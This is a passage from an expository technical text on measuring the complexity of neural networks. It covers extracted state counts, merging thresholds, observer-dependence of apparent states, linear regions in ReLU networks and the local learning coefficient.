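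Using several circles reduces this problem, because two vectors that are close on one circle can be far apart on another. The constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate with just its main circle and 91.4% accurate with three circles. Its state count would therefore depend on which circles a projection kept, as well as on the threshold.

Researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped together all the neurons that contribute to each learned representation and studied these groups across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural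 Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract procedure in both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several pieces of partial information about it.

In that account, a neuron responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals. The responses of one group of neurons in a Pizza network repeat about every 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Each group provides a clue, and several groups with different intervals together determine the answer. The two networks can share this procedure and still calculate each clue differently, so whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on the level of description. A state count doesn't determine which level to use, and equal counts at the input and output are compatible with the networks using the same algorithm or different ones.

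### Tasks that need unbounded memory

Some tasks need more states than any finite automaton has. One is recognizing strings in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. After each additional a, the machine must require one more b, so it needs a different state for every possible number of a's. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn to predict languages of this kind, and some that need a more powerful form of memory.

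If the test strings contain at most N a's, an automaton needs N + 1 states while it reads the a's, N more once the b's begin, and one for strings that have already broken the rule. That gives 22 states for N = 10 and 2,002 for N = 1,000. The rule is the same in both cases, so the number of states grows only because the test strings are longer.

Other rules require the number of states to grow exponentially with input length. A network that has to accept a binary string, then a marker, then the same string in reverse needs a separate state for every possible first half, because each has a different correct ending. First halves of up to ten symbols require 2,047 states, the same number as in the prefix tree of a network that memorises its training data. A network that has learned the general rule can't have fewer, so a high count here isn't evidence of memorisation.

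Repeating the count with longer inputs can help identify such tasks. If the network solves its task, a count that levels off suggests a finite automaton, and one that grows in proportion to the input length suggests a counter. But the merging threshold can make a counter look finite. Suppose a network starts with the value 1, halves it for every a and doubles it for every b, so that equal numbers of a's and b's return it to 1. The value is 1/64 after six a's and 1/128 after seven, and the gaps keep shrinking until they fall below the threshold and the states are merged.

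With a threshold of 0.01, single linkage merges all the values from six a's onwards, so the count is seven however many a's the strings contain. The merged values are still distinct in the network, and later input can separate them. The values after seven and eight a's are only 0.004 apart, but seven b's then bring them to 1 and 0.5. With 32-bit numbers, the network could halve its value 149 times before the value rounded to zero, so it could handle runs far longer than a seven-state description suggests.

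### Does the observer create the states?

The halving counter shows how an extracted automaton can be an illusion, as Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold*. Kolen and Pollack (1993) go further in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, claiming that observing a system more or less finely can change both the number of apparent states and the class of machine that seems needed to describe it. On this view, such complexity can't be an objective property of the system.

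For example, a point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step never returns to exactly the same place and eventually visits every part of the circle. An observer can count two states or ten by dividing the circle into that many sectors, and nothing in the motion makes either number more correct.

*Complexity through the Observation of Simple Systems* (Cavaliere and Leupold, 2009) surveys formal results in which the observer contributes even more. A restricted kind of grammar and a finite-state observer can together carry out any computation that a computer can, though neither can do so alone. Similarly, in state counting, a complicated rule for merging or labelling vectors may perform part of the computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

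The objection is stronger for raw groups of vectors than for the minimised count, because the states of a minimal automaton differ in the answers they lead to. Once a researcher has decided how to read the output, for example by rounding it to 0 or 1, changing the threshold for grouping vectors can't change which sequences need separate states. *Computational Mechanics* sets out a research programme with the similar aim of detecting what a dynamical system is intrinsically computing.

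The network's dynamics can also make some divisions less arbitrary than others. If its update pulls nearby vectors together, as in the bound with c below 1, it corrects small errors by moving vectors towards particular places in the space. Adding a disturbance of size η at every step raises the largest possible error only to (ε + η)/(1 − c). If the representatives are more than twice that distance apart, the disturbances never cause one state to be mistaken for another. Chung and colleagues found this kind of error correction in experiments with a tanh network. The point on the circle has no error correction, because a displaced point stays displaced.

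Noise also limits how many states any system can use reliably. Suppose each of D activations lies between −1 and 1, and noise can shift each by up to η. Two activation vectors remain distinguishable only if they differ by more than 2η in at least one activation, and at most (1 + 1/η)ᴰ vectors can all differ from one another by this much. With η = 0.1, the limit is 121 for two units but about 10¹⁰⁴ for 100 units. Noise is therefore an objective reason to treat the network as finite, but in a network of realistic size the limit is far too high to determine the count.

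Das and Mozer avoided the problem by making the division into states part of the network. They assumed that the network should always be in one of a finite set of states and that inaccurate weights add noise to that state. Their architecture, DOLCE, combines a standard recurrent network with a clustering step that recovers the intended state as the network learns. As with the codebook transformers, the designers built in the discrete states, so ordinary networks still need the tests of outputs and error correction.

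### Measures without a distance threshold

Some measures of complexity don't need a merging threshold. For each input to a ReLU network, one can record which units have a positive output as a list of ones and zeros, called an activation pattern. Two inputs either share a pattern or don't. Multiplying all the hidden activations by the same positive number doesn't change the patterns, but it can change a state count that uses a fixed threshold.

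Activation patterns don't correspond one-to-one with states, however. A unit that counts by taking the values 1, 2 and 3 is active at each value, so one pattern covers three states. Conversely, pre-ReLU values of 0.001 and −0.001 produce different patterns, although the resulting activations differ by only 0.001.

A ReLU network's patterns divide its input space into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Researchers often use the number of these linear regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a region that can give different counts. Two depend on how the network is built, and the other four depend only on the function it computes.

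Stargalla and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has eight activation patterns, but its function consists of only three linear formulas, 0, −x and −y. Like raw and minimised state counts, the two numbers differ because the first describes the network and the second describes its function. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with a single hidden layer, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Researchers can still count the patterns that a chosen set of inputs produces, but that number depends on the inputs, as a state count does.

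Linear regions may still change during training in a similar way to states. Van Rossem and Saxe note that in earlier work, a measure of local complexity followed a pattern like the rise and fall of their attention count. That measure estimates how many boundaries between linear regions lie near the data, and so how finely the network divides the space around an input. A state count depends instead on which inputs the network treats alike.

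The local learning coefficient measures the complexity of the trained weights instead. It asks how much the weights can vary before the loss rises noticeably. Let V(r) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within r of the minimum. For small r,

V(r) ≈ C·rᵏ

where C is a constant and the exponent k is the local learning coefficient. In some cases the formula also includes a logarithmic factor. If a model has one weight x and its loss is x², the loss stays below r over a range of width 2r^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and the coefficient is 1/4. With d weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum it is d/2, and directions in which the weights can change freely reduce it.

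A low coefficient means that a relatively large volume of weight settings gives nearly the same loss. It doesn't measure how many states the network uses or how they connect. Rescaling the hidden states without changing any output leaves the coefficient unchanged, though it can change a count made with a fixed merging threshold. In large networks, however, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling nearby weights, and the estimate can depend on the sampler's settings.
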